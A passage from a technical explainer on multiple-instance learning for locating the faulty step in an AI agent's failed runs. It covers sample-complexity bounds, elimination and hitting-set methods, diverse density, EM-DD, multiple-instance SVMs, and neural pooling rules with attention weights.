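The left side grows exponentially with dᵣ and the right side only as a power of it, so dᵣ can't be very large. Sabato and Tishby simplify the inequality to get their formula. Solving the inequality numerically for d = 10 gives tighter limits on dᵣ, 104 for 50 steps and 142 for 500.

### Why the logarithm can't be removed

The length of the runs can matter this much. For any d, Sabato and Tishby construct a class of step rules with VC dimension at most d whose VC dimension for runs is at least d⌊log₂ r⌋. For d = 10 and r = 50, this lower bound is 50, and the upper bound is 162.

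The construction is easiest to follow with d = 1 and three runs of eight steps, where all 24 steps are distinct. Each of eight rules, numbered 0 to 7, can flag steps at only one position. Rule 3, for example, can flag only the fourth step of a run. In binary, 3 is 011, so the rule flags that step in two of the runs but not in the other. The eight binary numbers give all eight patterns of failure and success over the three runs, so the VC dimension for runs is at least 3. But no two steps can receive all four combinations of labels. No rule flags two steps at different positions, and only one rule can flag either of two steps at the same position, so the VC dimension for steps is 1.

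Sabato and Tishby also prove a lower bound for linear rules, which, unlike the rules above, people use in practice. With n features and runs of r steps, the VC dimension for runs is at least ⌊n/3⌋ × ⌊log₂ 2r⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 features and 50 steps, this is about 2,000, and the upper bound is about 16,000. These are worst-case figures, so they are a better guide to how the need for data grows than to how many runs a particular project should collect.

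### From predicting failures to finding steps

All of these VC bounds concern bag error, so they don't guarantee that a learner labels individual steps correctly. For example, Sabato and Tishby's upper bound holds even when a run's label is the exclusive or of its step labels. In that case, a learner can mislabel both steps of every two-step run and still predict every run correctly.

Under the standard assumption, the coverage condition ensures that at most (1 + M)e of all runs have a wrongly flagged clean step, where e is the bag error. When M is 9, keeping that share to at most 1% requires a bag error of at most 0.1%, which takes about ten times as many runs as a bag error of 1%. In the example with at most five faulty types among 200, the number of runs rises from about 2,500 to 25,000. In general, limiting false flags multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1 + M.

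This leaves out missed faults. The main theorem of *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* covers them as well as false flags, and puts the number of examples needed for a step error of ε at no more than the order of

(1/(γε)) × (d log(1/(γε)) + log(1/δ)).

Each example is one random step from a fresh run, with that run's label. Here γ is again the lowest probability that a clean step came from a successful run, so 1/γ corresponds to 1 + M.

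Run length can have a large effect on γ, although it doesn't appear in this formula. If the r steps of a run are independent, a clean step comes from a success only when the other r − 1 steps are also clean. With 1% of steps faulty, γ is 0.61 for 50 steps and 0.0066 for 500, so 1/γ rises from 1.6 to about 150. The VC bound for predicting failures rises by only 41% over the same range. With 5% of steps faulty, γ for 500 steps is below one in a hundred billion, so there would be practically no successes to learn from. γ would be higher for an agent whose errors cluster in a few runs, because more of its runs would be free of errors.

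Finding faults in longer runs also requires a lower step error. If each failed run has one fault among 50 steps, at most 2% of all steps are faulty, so a rule that never flags anything has a step error of at most 2% but finds no faults. A rule that locates them needs a step error well below 1/50, or well below 1/500 for runs of 500 steps. Since the bound grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, a tenfold increase in length raises it at least tenfold, even if γ stays the same. The logarithm in Sabato and Tishby's bound helps with predicting failures, but we can infer little from it about how many labelled runs are needed to find their causes.

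### What more detailed labels would save

Suppose instead that an expert marks the first faulty step of every failed run. Balcan and colleagues show that the number of runs needed is then at most of order

(d log T + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where T is the greatest number of steps in a run. Length again enters through a logarithm, much as it does with labels on whole runs. However, the error rate ε now measures localization. A rule is right about a failed run only if the first step it rejects is the first faulty one, and right about a successful run only if it accepts every step. The result needs no coverage condition. More detailed labels may therefore save few runs compared with the bound for predicting failures, but the learner can locate the fault at the end.

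If the expert labels every step, the bound does not depend on the length of the trajectory. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that the number of labelled lists needed is of the same order as the number of examples needed to learn from single items, even though one wrong label makes the whole list count as an error. In theory, learning to label all 500 steps of a run correctly takes as many examples as learning to label single steps, up to a constant factor, but each example requires 500 labels.

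Whether expert labels are worth paying for depends mainly on M. Very roughly, if M is 9, a developer might need ten times as many runs to limit false flags when the runs are labelled only as failed or successful as when an expert labels them. The extra runs are worthwhile if a test suite can label them automatically and an expert would take hours over each, but they may not be if M is in the hundreds.

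These guarantees all assume that future runs resemble the labelled ones. Balcan and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail when a language model uses a learned checker. After the checker rejects a step, the model replaces it and tries again until the checker accepts the whole solution. The solutions may then look quite different from the training data, and the repeated attempts give the checker many chances to make a mistake. They also study stronger guarantees, under which, for most problems, the checker accepts no faulty solution, but learning such a checker requires known correct solutions as training data.

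### Labels that add up

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a more optimistic result about whole-run labels in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It assumes that every step earns a reward and that the learner sees the total for each run. A step's reward depends only on the action and the current state, which contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. The paper also assumes that the learner's candidate reward functions include the true one. Finally, the recorded runs must cover the behaviour of the policy (the rule for choosing actions) under study, which means that this policy reaches no combination of state and action more than C times as often as the policy that produced the data.

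Under these assumptions, the learner can fit a reward for each step by making the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. With n runs of H steps and |R| candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated average total is at most of order

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that learning a good policy from each run's total reward takes no more data than learning it from the reward of each step, apart from powers of the run length H. Because of those powers, runs ten times as long could require a thousand times as many runs under this bound.

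Errors on different steps could cancel, so that the totals are right for the recorded runs but wrong for a new policy. The proof addresses this by considering a state in the middle of a run. Given that state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it. If the errors before and after varied much, they could not keep cancelling, and the totals would be wrong for the recorded runs too. But constant errors can still cancel, for example when the learner gives too much credit to the steps before the state and too little to those after it. This is harmless when estimating a policy's total reward, but it would mislead someone looking for the step at fault.

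*Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) gives a simple example of how much information a total or an average can lose. Suppose every step has a score drawn at random between 0 and 1, each run is labelled with its average score, and a learner predicts ½ for everything. Its mean squared error on steps is 1/12, or about 0.083. On runs of k steps it is 1/(12k), or about 0.0017 for 50 steps, because the differences average out. So a learner can have a low error on runs without having learned anything about individual steps.

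Success and failure labels do not fit the additive setting naturally either, since a second fault would change a total but not a failure label. Giving the first faulty step a penalty of 1 and later ones nothing would make the total 1 for every failure, but a step's penalty would then depend on whether an error had already occurred. Since nobody observes that directly, the state would have to include the whole history. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note a similar problem for language models when each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action. The state is then all the text so far, and C becomes as large as the corresponding ratio for complete trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length.

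Per-step rewards can also be far more informative when the agent collects its own data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that learns from total rewards alone. It needs on the order of H³/ε² runs, multiplied by a measure of how varied the agent's possible behaviour is. But the paper also describes a problem with only two steps per run, where the reward depends on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² runs are enough if the agent sees a reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total.

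## Which algorithms search for the faulty step, and what do they guarantee?

Elimination, the method behind the coding agent's table, takes two passes over the logs. The first lists every step type that occurs in a success, and the second deletes those types from the failures. Applied to the agent's first four runs, it leaves {delete, overwrite} in each of the two failures. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps in the logs, so even a million runs are manageable.

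The remaining suspects can include many symptoms and rare clean types. A developer might prefer the shortest list that explains all the failures, but that list is much harder to compute.

### The shortest list of suspects

After elimination, a set of types explains the failures if it contains at least one remaining suspect from each failure. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the logs, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is NP-hard even if every failure has just two suspects. In that case, each type can be drawn as a point and each failure as a line joining its two suspects, and the task is to find the fewest points that touch every line. This is the vertex cover problem, which Richard Karp included in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems.

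A greedy method is fast but approximate. It picks the step type that occurs in the most unexplained failures, sets those failures aside, and repeats. Suppose six failures remain, with "install" in failures 1 to 3, "migrate" in 4 to 6, and "restart" in 2 to 5. The greedy method picks "restart" first because it occurs in four failures. It then has to add "install" for failure 1 and "migrate" for failure 6, so it returns three types, although "install" and "migrate" alone explain all six failures.

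If k types can explain all n failures, the greedy method picks at most k ln n types, rounded up. At every stage, one of those k types explains at least 1/k of the remaining failures, so the greedy pick does too. After t picks, fewer than n × e^(−t/k) failures are unexplained, so none remain once t reaches k ln n. For 100 failures with three true causes, the limit is 14 picks. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a substantially better ratio to the smallest possible number of types than ln n.

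These results describe the worst case, and many logs are easier. If elimination leaves 20 suspect steps, a computer can check all of their roughly one million subsets in seconds.

The bigger problem is that the shortest list may be wrong. Suppose deletions cause half of an agent's failures, overwrites cause the other half, and the agent searches for missing files after either one. The search occurs in every failure, so the smallest fault set contains only the search and omits both real causes. Elimination would have kept all three as candidates.

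### One random step from each run

When hardly any step recurs, the learner has to find a rule for labelling steps rather than a list of step types. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, reduce this problem to ordinary classification. Their method draws one step at random from each run, gives it the run's label, and discards the rest. This produces single labelled steps with one-sided noise, as in Doran and Ray's proof.

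Suppose each run has 20 independent steps, and each step is faulty with probability 0.02. A run succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, so 33% of runs fail. Only about 6% (0.02/0.33) of the steps in failed runs are faulty. A clean step gets the label "faulty" when at least one of the other 19 steps in its run is faulty, which has probability 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 32%. If we draw one step from each of 1,000 runs, we expect the following counts.

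| | Labelled faulty | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 20 | 0 |
| Clean steps | 312 | 668 |

Although 94% of the "faulty" labels are wrong, the data are still useful. A clean step's label depends only on the other steps in its trajectory, so every kind of clean step is wrongly labelled 32% of the time. A learner can therefore look for the rule that flags as many as possible of the 332 steps labelled faulty and none of the other 668. A rule that wrongly flags a kind of clean step making up 1% of all steps has only about a 0.1% chance of flagging none of the 668.

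Drawing a single step from each run keeps the errors in the labels independent. If all 20 steps were used, their labels would be right or wrong together. Drawing only one leaves 95% of the steps unused, so Blum and Kalai give a second, more complicated reduction for learners that need only estimated frequencies rather than individual examples. For axis-parallel rectangles (boxes whose sides line up with the features), this reduction needs fewer runs than earlier work by Auer and colleagues, by a factor of roughly the run length. According to a survey by Auer, the first result for rectangles, by Long and Tan in 1996, also required a product distribution, in which the features of a step are independent of one another.

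So when steps are independent, bags add little computational difficulty. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) observe that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also efficiently learnable from labels with one-sided random noise, although nobody has proved that this must be so.

Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, use the same assumption to estimate the step error itself. Their method needs to know the share of clean steps, π. In the example this follows from the success rate, since π²⁰ = 0.67 gives π = 0.98. For a rule f, let L(f(x), 1) be the penalty for its output on step x if the step is faulty, and L(f(x), 0) the penalty if it is clean. Then the average penalty over all steps is

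E[L(f(x), 1)] + π × E[L(f(x), 0) − L(f(x), 1) | x comes from a success].

The first term treats every step as faulty. The second corrects this for the clean steps, using steps from successful runs as a sample of clean steps. Peng and Zhang also penalise rules that contradict the run labels, and they report step-level results close to those of a model trained on step labels. However, they assembled their bags by drawing images and texts at random, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

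The independence assumption is false for an agent. If the coding agent searches for missing files only after a deletion, the search is labelled "faulty" every time instead of 32% of the time. Blum and Kalai's reduction would treat this as a clean signal. The search never appears in the correction term of Peng and Zhang's formula, so a rule scores better if it flags the search. The developer could not detect the problem from the output of either method.

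### Hard cases when steps depend on one another

Without independence, even simple rules can be computationally hard to learn. For example, a linear rule flags a step when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If every step has its own label, standard methods efficiently find a linear rule that fits all the labels, provided one exists. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2011) prove in *On Multiple-Instance Learning of Halfspaces* that when only runs are labelled, deciding whether any linear rule fits all the labels is NP-complete, even if no run has more than three steps.

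They do this by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into a set of runs. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The translation has three parts.

- Each variable gets its own axis and two steps, at +1 and −1 on that axis. They stand for "true" and "false", and one failed run contains both.
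- Each clause becomes a failed run with up to three steps. The example above becomes {+1 on axis 1, −1 on axis 2, +1 on axis 3}.
- One successful run contains a single step at the origin.

A linear rule that does not flag the origin can flag at most one of two opposite points. Each variable's failed run requires the rule to flag at least one, so it flags exactly one, and that point sets the variable's value. Each clause's run must also contain a flagged step, which is a part of the clause that these values make true. A rule that fits all the runs therefore exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

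Blum and Kalai's efficient method doesn't contradict this, because it only has to work for runs whose steps are drawn independently, whereas this proof can use any collection of runs.

An older and stronger result applies to rectangles. *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, journal version 1998), as restated by Sabato and Tishby, considers algorithms that learn rectangles from runs with arbitrary dependence between steps. If such an algorithm ran in time polynomial in both the run length and the number of features, it could also learn DNF formulas, which are lists of conditions joined by "or", where each condition joins simple facts by "and". If the algorithm must output a rectangle, it can exist only if RP = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone expects.

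For example, the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)" has two conditions, so each assignment of values to its variables becomes a run with two steps, one for each condition. Every step has two blocks of three features. In the step for the first condition, the first block holds the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ as zeros and ones, and the second block holds ½ everywhere. The other step swaps the two blocks. In each block, the rectangle's side for a variable runs from ½ to 1 if that block's condition needs the variable to be true, from 0 to ½ if it needs it to be false, and from 0 to 1 if the variable doesn't matter. Since ½ lies within every side, a step falls inside the rectangle exactly when its own condition holds. The run therefore contains a step inside the rectangle exactly when the formula is true, so finding the rectangle means finding the formula.

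Sabato and Tishby point out that an algorithm that tried to avoid this by outputting another kind of rule would still have to solve a long-standing open problem, which is how to learn DNF formulas efficiently in general with any kind of output. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, give evidence that this can't be done. They prove that if certain simple generators of random-looking bits exist, the problem is hard as soon as the number of conditions can grow without limit, however slowly.

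Neither construction resembles a typical log. In the puzzle, only the step at the origin occurs in a successful run. In the DNF construction, each step contains the whole assignment, so if a clean step occurs in one failed run, every run containing it fails. Both constructions violate the coverage condition, which fits Doran and Ray's conjecture about what makes the general problem hard.

### Sabato and Tishby's learner

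Sabato and Tishby give an algorithm that works for any dependence between steps, given a suitable learner for single steps. Its basic routine, MILearn, takes a set of weighted runs as input.

1. Give every step the label of its run.
2. Give each step of a successful run that run's full weight, and each step of a failed run only 1/r of its run's weight, where r is the greatest run length.
3. Pass the weighted steps to the single-step learner, which returns a rule for steps.
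4. Predict failure for every run that contains a flagged step. Compare this with predicting failure for every run, and keep whichever does better.

The weights are unequal because, under the standard assumption, a single flagged step is enough to label the whole run as failed, which is an error if the run succeeded and correct if it failed.

In the coding agent's first four runs, r is 4. If every run has weight ¼, each step in a success counts ¼ towards "clean" and each step in a failure counts 1/16 towards "faulty". Search steps have a net weight of 3/16 towards clean, while delete and overwrite steps each have 2/16 towards faulty. A learner that can flag any combination of step types therefore flags delete and overwrite, and predicts all four runs correctly. On these runs, MILearn gives the same answer as elimination.

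Sabato and Tishby's result becomes useful when no simple list of types exists, but it then requires a single-step learner that does nearly as well as the best rule that flags nothing in the successful runs, however the wrong labels in the failed runs are arranged. Blum and Kalai's learner has to cope only with random errors. Sabato and Tishby note that no efficient learner of the stronger kind is known for rectangles with many features, so their result doesn't conflict with the hardness proof. They point to one for linear rules whose scores change gradually from clean to faulty. Its running time grows like (L/ε)^L, where L measures how steep the change is and ε is the permitted error, so it is practical only when L is small.

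Even with a good single-step learner, one call to MILearn may do only slightly better than chance. If some step rule fits all the labels, the guarantee for runs of up to 20 steps is a weighted error of at most 49.4%. Sabato and Tishby therefore use boosting, which calls MILearn repeatedly, gives more weight each time to the runs that earlier rules got wrong, and finally takes a weighted vote. For m runs of up to r steps, their theorem sets the number of rounds at 32(2r − 1)² ln m, a worst-case figure that comes to about 450,000 for 10,000 runs of 20 steps. The total running time is still polynomial in the run length, which no earlier general method had achieved for dependent steps. However, the guarantee requires a number of runs that grows roughly with the square of their length, whereas the bound without any limit on computation grows with the logarithm of the length.

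The most general algorithm with a proof of efficiency predicts whether a run fails but does not locate the faulty step. It outputs a vote over rules, and although each rule flags steps, the vote as a whole does not. Suppose three rules have equal weight and flag delete, overwrite and test steps respectively. The vote predicts failure when a run contains at least two of the three types, so no single step accounts for the prediction.

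### Growing a box

The practical methods have weaker guarantees, but a developer can apply their output to single steps. The oldest is the algorithm that performed best of those Dietterich and colleagues tried on the musk data. It searches for the smallest box, in the space of step features, that contains at least one step from every failed run and no step from a successful one.

The algorithm starts with a tiny box around one step from a failed run. It repeatedly expands the box to include a step from another failed run, choosing the step that enlarges it least, until the box contains a step from every failed run. It then selects the features that best exclude the steps of successful runs and grows the box again using only those features. The resulting box fits the known failures so tightly that it would miss slightly different faults, so a last stage widens it by a statistical estimate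 of how much new faulty steps will vary.

The method labels a step as faulty if it falls inside the final box. The box grows greedily from a starting step, and if that step is clean, the box can expand around an irrelevant region. A single box is also poorly suited to several kinds of fault. If half the failures come from bad deletions and half from bad network requests, a box that covers both will probably cover many harmless steps in between.

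### Diverse density

In *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, Maron and Lozano-Perez (1998) look for a point instead of a box. The point should lie close to at least one step of every failed run and far from all steps of successful runs. They measure this with *diverse density*, so named because many nearby steps from one failed run count for less than single steps from several failed runs.

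To calculate it, we give a step at position x the value p = exp(−‖x − t‖²), which is 1 when the step is exactly at t and falls quickly with distance. Treat p as the probability that this step is an instance of the fault at t. The factor for a successful run is the probability that none of its steps is,

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and the factor for a failed run is 1 minus that product. This rule is called noisy-OR, since it turns the logical OR of the standard assumption into a probability. The diverse density of t is the product of the factors for all the runs.

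Suppose that a single number describes each step. Failure A has steps at 1 and 3, failure B has steps at 3.5 and 5, and one success has steps at 0.8 and 5.2. At t = 3, failure A's factor is 1 because one of its steps is at 3. Failure B's steps have p = 0.78 and p = 0.02, so its factor is 1 − 0.22 × 0.98 = 0.78. The success's two steps are both 2.2 away, each with p = 0.008, so its factor is 0.98. The product of the three factors is 0.77. The table compares this product with those for other candidates.

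| t | Failure A | Failure B | Success | Diverse density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The best point is at about 3.2, between one step from each failure. Flagging every step within, say, half a unit of that point selects the steps at 3 and 3.5 and no others. On real data, the method also learns each feature's weight in the distance and chooses the cut-off by cross-validation.

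Maron and Lozano-Perez search for the point with the highest diverse density by climbing from a starting point in whichever direction increases it. The climb can end on a local peak, so they repeat it from every step of every failed run, because one of these steps is probably close to the highest peak. Repeating the climb helps less with the feature weights, and the search for them can still end on a local peak. In a test with artificial data, they scattered 50 random points in each of ten bags and called a bag positive if any point fell in a small central square. The highest peak lay inside the square, while a simple count of nearby positive points minus negative ones gave no clear peak. They add that a chance cluster could have produced a higher peak elsewhere, a risk that shrinks as the number of bags grows.

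Noisy-OR can make t seem to explain a long failed run even when none of the run's steps is near t. If the run has 50 steps and each has p = 0.05, its factor is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.92. Mislabelled successes also cause errors. If an agent makes the faulty step at t, repairs the damage and succeeds, that one run gives t a diverse density of zero. A single false success likewise leads elimination to a wrong result.

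The basic version assumes one kind of fault. Maron and Lozano-Perez show how to search for two points at once and count a step as faulty if it is near either. This doubles the number of quantities to search over, and the developer has to decide how many kinds of fault there are.

### Guessing the faulty step and refitting

*EM-DD* (Zhang and Goldman, 2001) simplifies the search by alternating between two stages. It first picks the step in each run, failed or successful, that is closest to the current guess for t. It then uses only those steps to find the t with the highest diverse density. The "EM" in the name stands for expectation-maximisation, a general technique for problems where some of the data are hidden, in this case which step was responsible.

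With the three runs above and a poor initial guess of t = 1, the method picks the steps at 1, 3.5 and 0.8. The best point for these is about 2.3, a compromise between the two failures. The closest step in failure A is then the one at 3, and refitting moves t to 3.25. In the next round, the closest step in the success changes from 0.8 to 5.2, which moves t slightly back to 3.23, and the choices stop changing. This is the same peak as before, and the method identifies the steps at 3 and 3.5 as the faulty ones in the failed runs.

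Choosing one step per run removes the problem of many weak matches adding up, and makes the method more than 100 times faster on the larger musk data set. Zhang and Goldman sketch a proof that the method terminates, because it stops unless a round improves the fit, and there are only finitely many ways to choose one step from each run. But it may stop at a solution that is only locally best. In practice, they occasionally let the fit get slightly worse to escape such solutions, and cap the number of rounds instead of relying on the proof.

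*Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning* (Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann, 2002) applies the same alternation to a different kind of rule, the support vector machine. This rule separates two classes with a boundary chosen to make the margin between them as wide as possible, with a penalty for each example inside the margin or on the wrong side. Fitting one would be routine if every step's label were known, and the paper offers two ways to handle the unknown labels in failed runs.

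The version called mi-SVM searches over boundaries and step labels together. Every step in a successful run must be labelled clean, and every failed run must have at least one step labelled faulty. The procedure first labels every step of every failed run faulty and fits a boundary. It then relabels the steps of failed runs according to which side of the boundary they fall on. If this leaves a failed run with no step labelled faulty, its highest-scoring step is labelled faulty again. The procedure refits and relabels until the labels stop changing.

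MI-SVM, with capital letters, represents each failed run by a single step, the "witness". It starts with the average of each failed run's steps in place of a witness, then alternates between fitting a boundary and choosing each failed run's highest-scoring step as its new witness. Andrews and colleagues recommend mi-SVM for classifying single items and MI-SVM for classifying bags.

mi-SVM and MI-SVM have different biases when used to locate faulty steps. In the earlier example with 20 independent steps, 94% of the steps that mi-SVM initially labels faulty are clean. It relabels a clean step only if the step falls on the clean side of the boundary, so kinds of clean step that are rare in successful runs tend to stay labelled faulty. MI-SVM can identify one step in each failed run and miss a second fault without penalty, because the run's steps other than the witness don't affect its objective.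 Its starting point, the average of the steps in each failed run, is also poor for long runs, because an average of 19 clean steps and one faulty step looks mostly clean.

Finding the best solution in either version means solving a mixed-integer program, which has both continuous and yes-or-no unknowns. Andrews and colleagues say that existing tools cannot do this efficiently even for data sets of moderate size. The alternating procedure finds a local optimum. When they changed how many labels it updated at a time, it reached different solutions, which confirmed that there were other local optima nearby.

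None of these objectives can distinguish delete from overwrite in the coding agent's first four runs. Diverse density has two equally high peaks, and EM-DD and MI-SVM still return only one of the two steps, depending on the starting point or a tie-breaking rule. A developer can detect this kind of ambiguity by starting the search from many points and checking whether equally good solutions identify different steps.

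### What the musk scores measure

The table gives the published results of all these methods on the two musk data sets, as the percentage of molecules each classified correctly in cross-validation.

| Method | 92 molecules | 102 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Diverse density | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| EM-DD, as published | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| EM-DD, as rerun by Andrews and colleagues | 84.8 | 84.9 |
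| mi-SVM | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| MI-SVM | 77.9 | 84.3 |

EM-DD's scores are the highest but also the least trustworthy. Andrews and colleagues noticed that its published procedure seemed to use the test data to choose among solutions from different starting points. Zhang and Goldman's pseudo-code supports this, because it records the lowest error from any starting point on each held-out part of the data. When Andrews and colleagues used the training data to choose the solution instead, accuracy fell by 12 points on the smaller set and 11 on the larger.

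The rectangle scores have a similar problem. Zhang and Goldman report that the algorithm's designers tuned its settings on test data from the smaller set and then used the same settings for both sets. Maron and Lozano-Perez count 72 molecules that appear in both, so the larger set is not a fresh test either. The rectangle method's score of 89.2%, which made it look much better than an ordinary decision tree, is therefore probably somewhat too high. Most of the remaining differences are small. For example, diverse density and mi-SVM differ by between one and two molecules out of 92.

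Andrews and colleagues also tested their methods on text, which is closer to an agent's log. They split medical abstracts into overlapping passages of up to 50 words and labelled each whole abstract by topic. The choice of kernel, which determines the shapes a boundary can take, sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. On one topic, mi-SVM classified 79.6% of documents correctly with a straight boundary and 52.6% with a common type of curved boundary.

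Like the molecule scores, these scores measure only bag error. Peng and Zhang cite later comparisons in which methods trained to predict bag labels generally did poorly on single instances. There is also little theory. Sabato and Tishby observed in 2011 that diverse density, EM-DD and both support vector methods had no guarantee of accuracy on new data. The sample bounds in their own paper partly fill this gap, but only for predicting whether a trajectory failed.

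## Do neural networks trained on trajectory labels learn which step is at fault?

Diverse density and the support vector methods use step features chosen beforehand, whereas a neural network learns both a numerical description of each step, called an embedding, and the rule for scoring it. Jia and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the network gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and a pooling rule combines these into one score P for the trajectory. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −ln P for a failed trajectory and −ln(1 − P) for a successful one.

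A developer could identify faulty steps from a network's scores if the network had to give those steps high scores to predict outcomes well. Whether this works depends heavily on the pooling rule.

### Five pooling rules

Suppose the network scores the steps of the coding agent's failed run at 0.1 for read, 0.6 for delete, 0.3 for overwrite and 0.2 for test. Max pooling takes the highest score, so P is 0.6. Mean pooling takes the average, so P is 0.3. Noisy-OR, the rule from diverse density, treats the scores as independent probabilities, so P is 1 − (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.80.

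Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a rule that learns how much each step should count. If hₖ is the embedding of step k, its attention weight is

aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(V hⱼ)),

where the network learns the matrix V and the vector w. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The rule averages the embeddings using these weights, and a classifier g turns the average into a score for the run:

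P = g(a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ).

This rule pools embeddings without scoring individual steps. To compare it with the others, suppose each embedding is the log-odds of the step's score, ln(p/(1 − p)), and g turns log-odds back into a probability. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, P is 0.31.

Conjunctive pooling applies the attention weights to the step scores instead, so P = a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ. With the same weights, P is 0.33.

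Ilse and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pooling embeddings predicts bag labels better than pooling scores. But Du, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, warn that networks of this kind can get worse while learning their embeddings.

### Where the training signal goes

The more a step's score affects P, the more training changes that score. The table shows how fast P rises with each step's score when the attention weights stay fixed.

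| Pooling | P | Read (0.1) | Delete (0.6) | Overwrite (0.3) | Test (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Conjunctive | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With max pooling, each run trains only its highest-scoring step. If a failed run's highest-scoring step is clean, training raises the wrong score, and only successful runs with similar steps can lower it again. A second fault in the same run gets no training signal. Max pooling also wastes much of the information in a successful run, because every step is known to be clean but training lowers only the highest score. Jia and colleagues found that max pooling collapsed when the instances were prefixes, and they replaced it with a softmax-weighted rule.

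Mean pooling trains every score equally, and it can also penalize correct step scores more than uninformative ones. Suppose half of all runs fail, and each failed run has one faulty step out of 20. Correct scores, 1 for the faulty step and 0 for the rest, give a failed run a predicted failure probability of only 0.05 and a penalty (log loss) of 3.0. Successful runs have no penalty, so the average is 1.5. A network that has learned nothing and gives every step a score of 0.5 has an average penalty of only 0.69.

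Noisy-OR makes better use of successes. The penalty for a successful run is the sum of −ln(1 − pₖ) over its steps, the same as if each step were labelled clean. In a failed run, training raises the log-odds of step k at a rate of pₖ(1 − P)/P, which is proportional to the step's current score. The steps that already score highest therefore get the largest increases, and only training on successful runs can correct this if those steps are not at fault. Once P is close to 1, the signal fades for every step in the run. In a long run this can happen before the network has identified a fault, because many low scores add up to a high P, as they did in diverse density.

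With attention, training also changes the weights. In conjunctive pooling, raising the number inside the exponential for step k changes P at a rate of aₖ(pₖ − P). Training therefore moves weight towards steps that score above P in a failed run, which in the example means delete alone, and towards the steps that look cleanest in a successful run. Attention pooling follows the same formula with log-odds in place of the scores. The weight goes to whichever steps best support the label, and these can be signs of success as well as faults.

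### What an attention weight measures

Researchers often present attention weights as showing which instances are positive. Ilse and colleagues more cautiously say that positive instances should "ideally" get high weights, and describe the weights as a proxy for instance scores.

In the coding agent's run, overwrite has the highest weight, 0.6. But its score is 0.3, which is below one half, so it does more than any other step to make attention pooling predict success. A weight shows how much a step affects the prediction, but not whether it moves the prediction towards failure or success. The weights also add up to 1 in every run, so some step has the highest weight even in a run without faults.

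A network can also predict perfectly with uninformative weights. Suppose its embedding is 100 for a faulty step and 0 for a clean one, and every step in a four-step run has a weight of 0.25. The weighted average is then at least 25 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, so the classifier separates them easily, but a developer who looked only at the weights couldn't tell which step was faulty.

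Training won't necessarily correct either problem if the network already predicts the outcomes. If the classifier g is linear, a developer can do better by ignoring the weights and applying g to each step's embedding separately. The resulting score shows whether the step moves the prediction towards failure or success, but it can still be wrong.

### Testing for forbidden evidence

Suppose the coding agent commits its changes at the end of every successful run and never in a failed one. A network could then predict every outcome from the commit alone, without learning anything about faults. The standard assumption rules out this kind of evidence. A run fails because of something it contains, so adding a clean step to a failed run can't make it a success.

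Neither max pooling of step scores nor noisy-OR can use the commit in this way, because under both rules an extra step can never lower the predicted probability of failure. Attention pooling can, because it only has to give the commit a large weight whenever there is one and predict failure otherwise.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, devised an artificial test of whether networks do this. Their bags contain random points with 16 features each, and positive bags also contain a few points from slightly different distributions. In the training data, every negative bag includes an obvious bait point, which plays the same role as the commit. In the test data, the bait appears in the positive bags instead. This switch should not affect a model that satisfies the standard assumption, but one that relies on the bait will get its predictions backwards.

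They measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random positive bag gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means the model ranks every negative bag above every positive one. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test.

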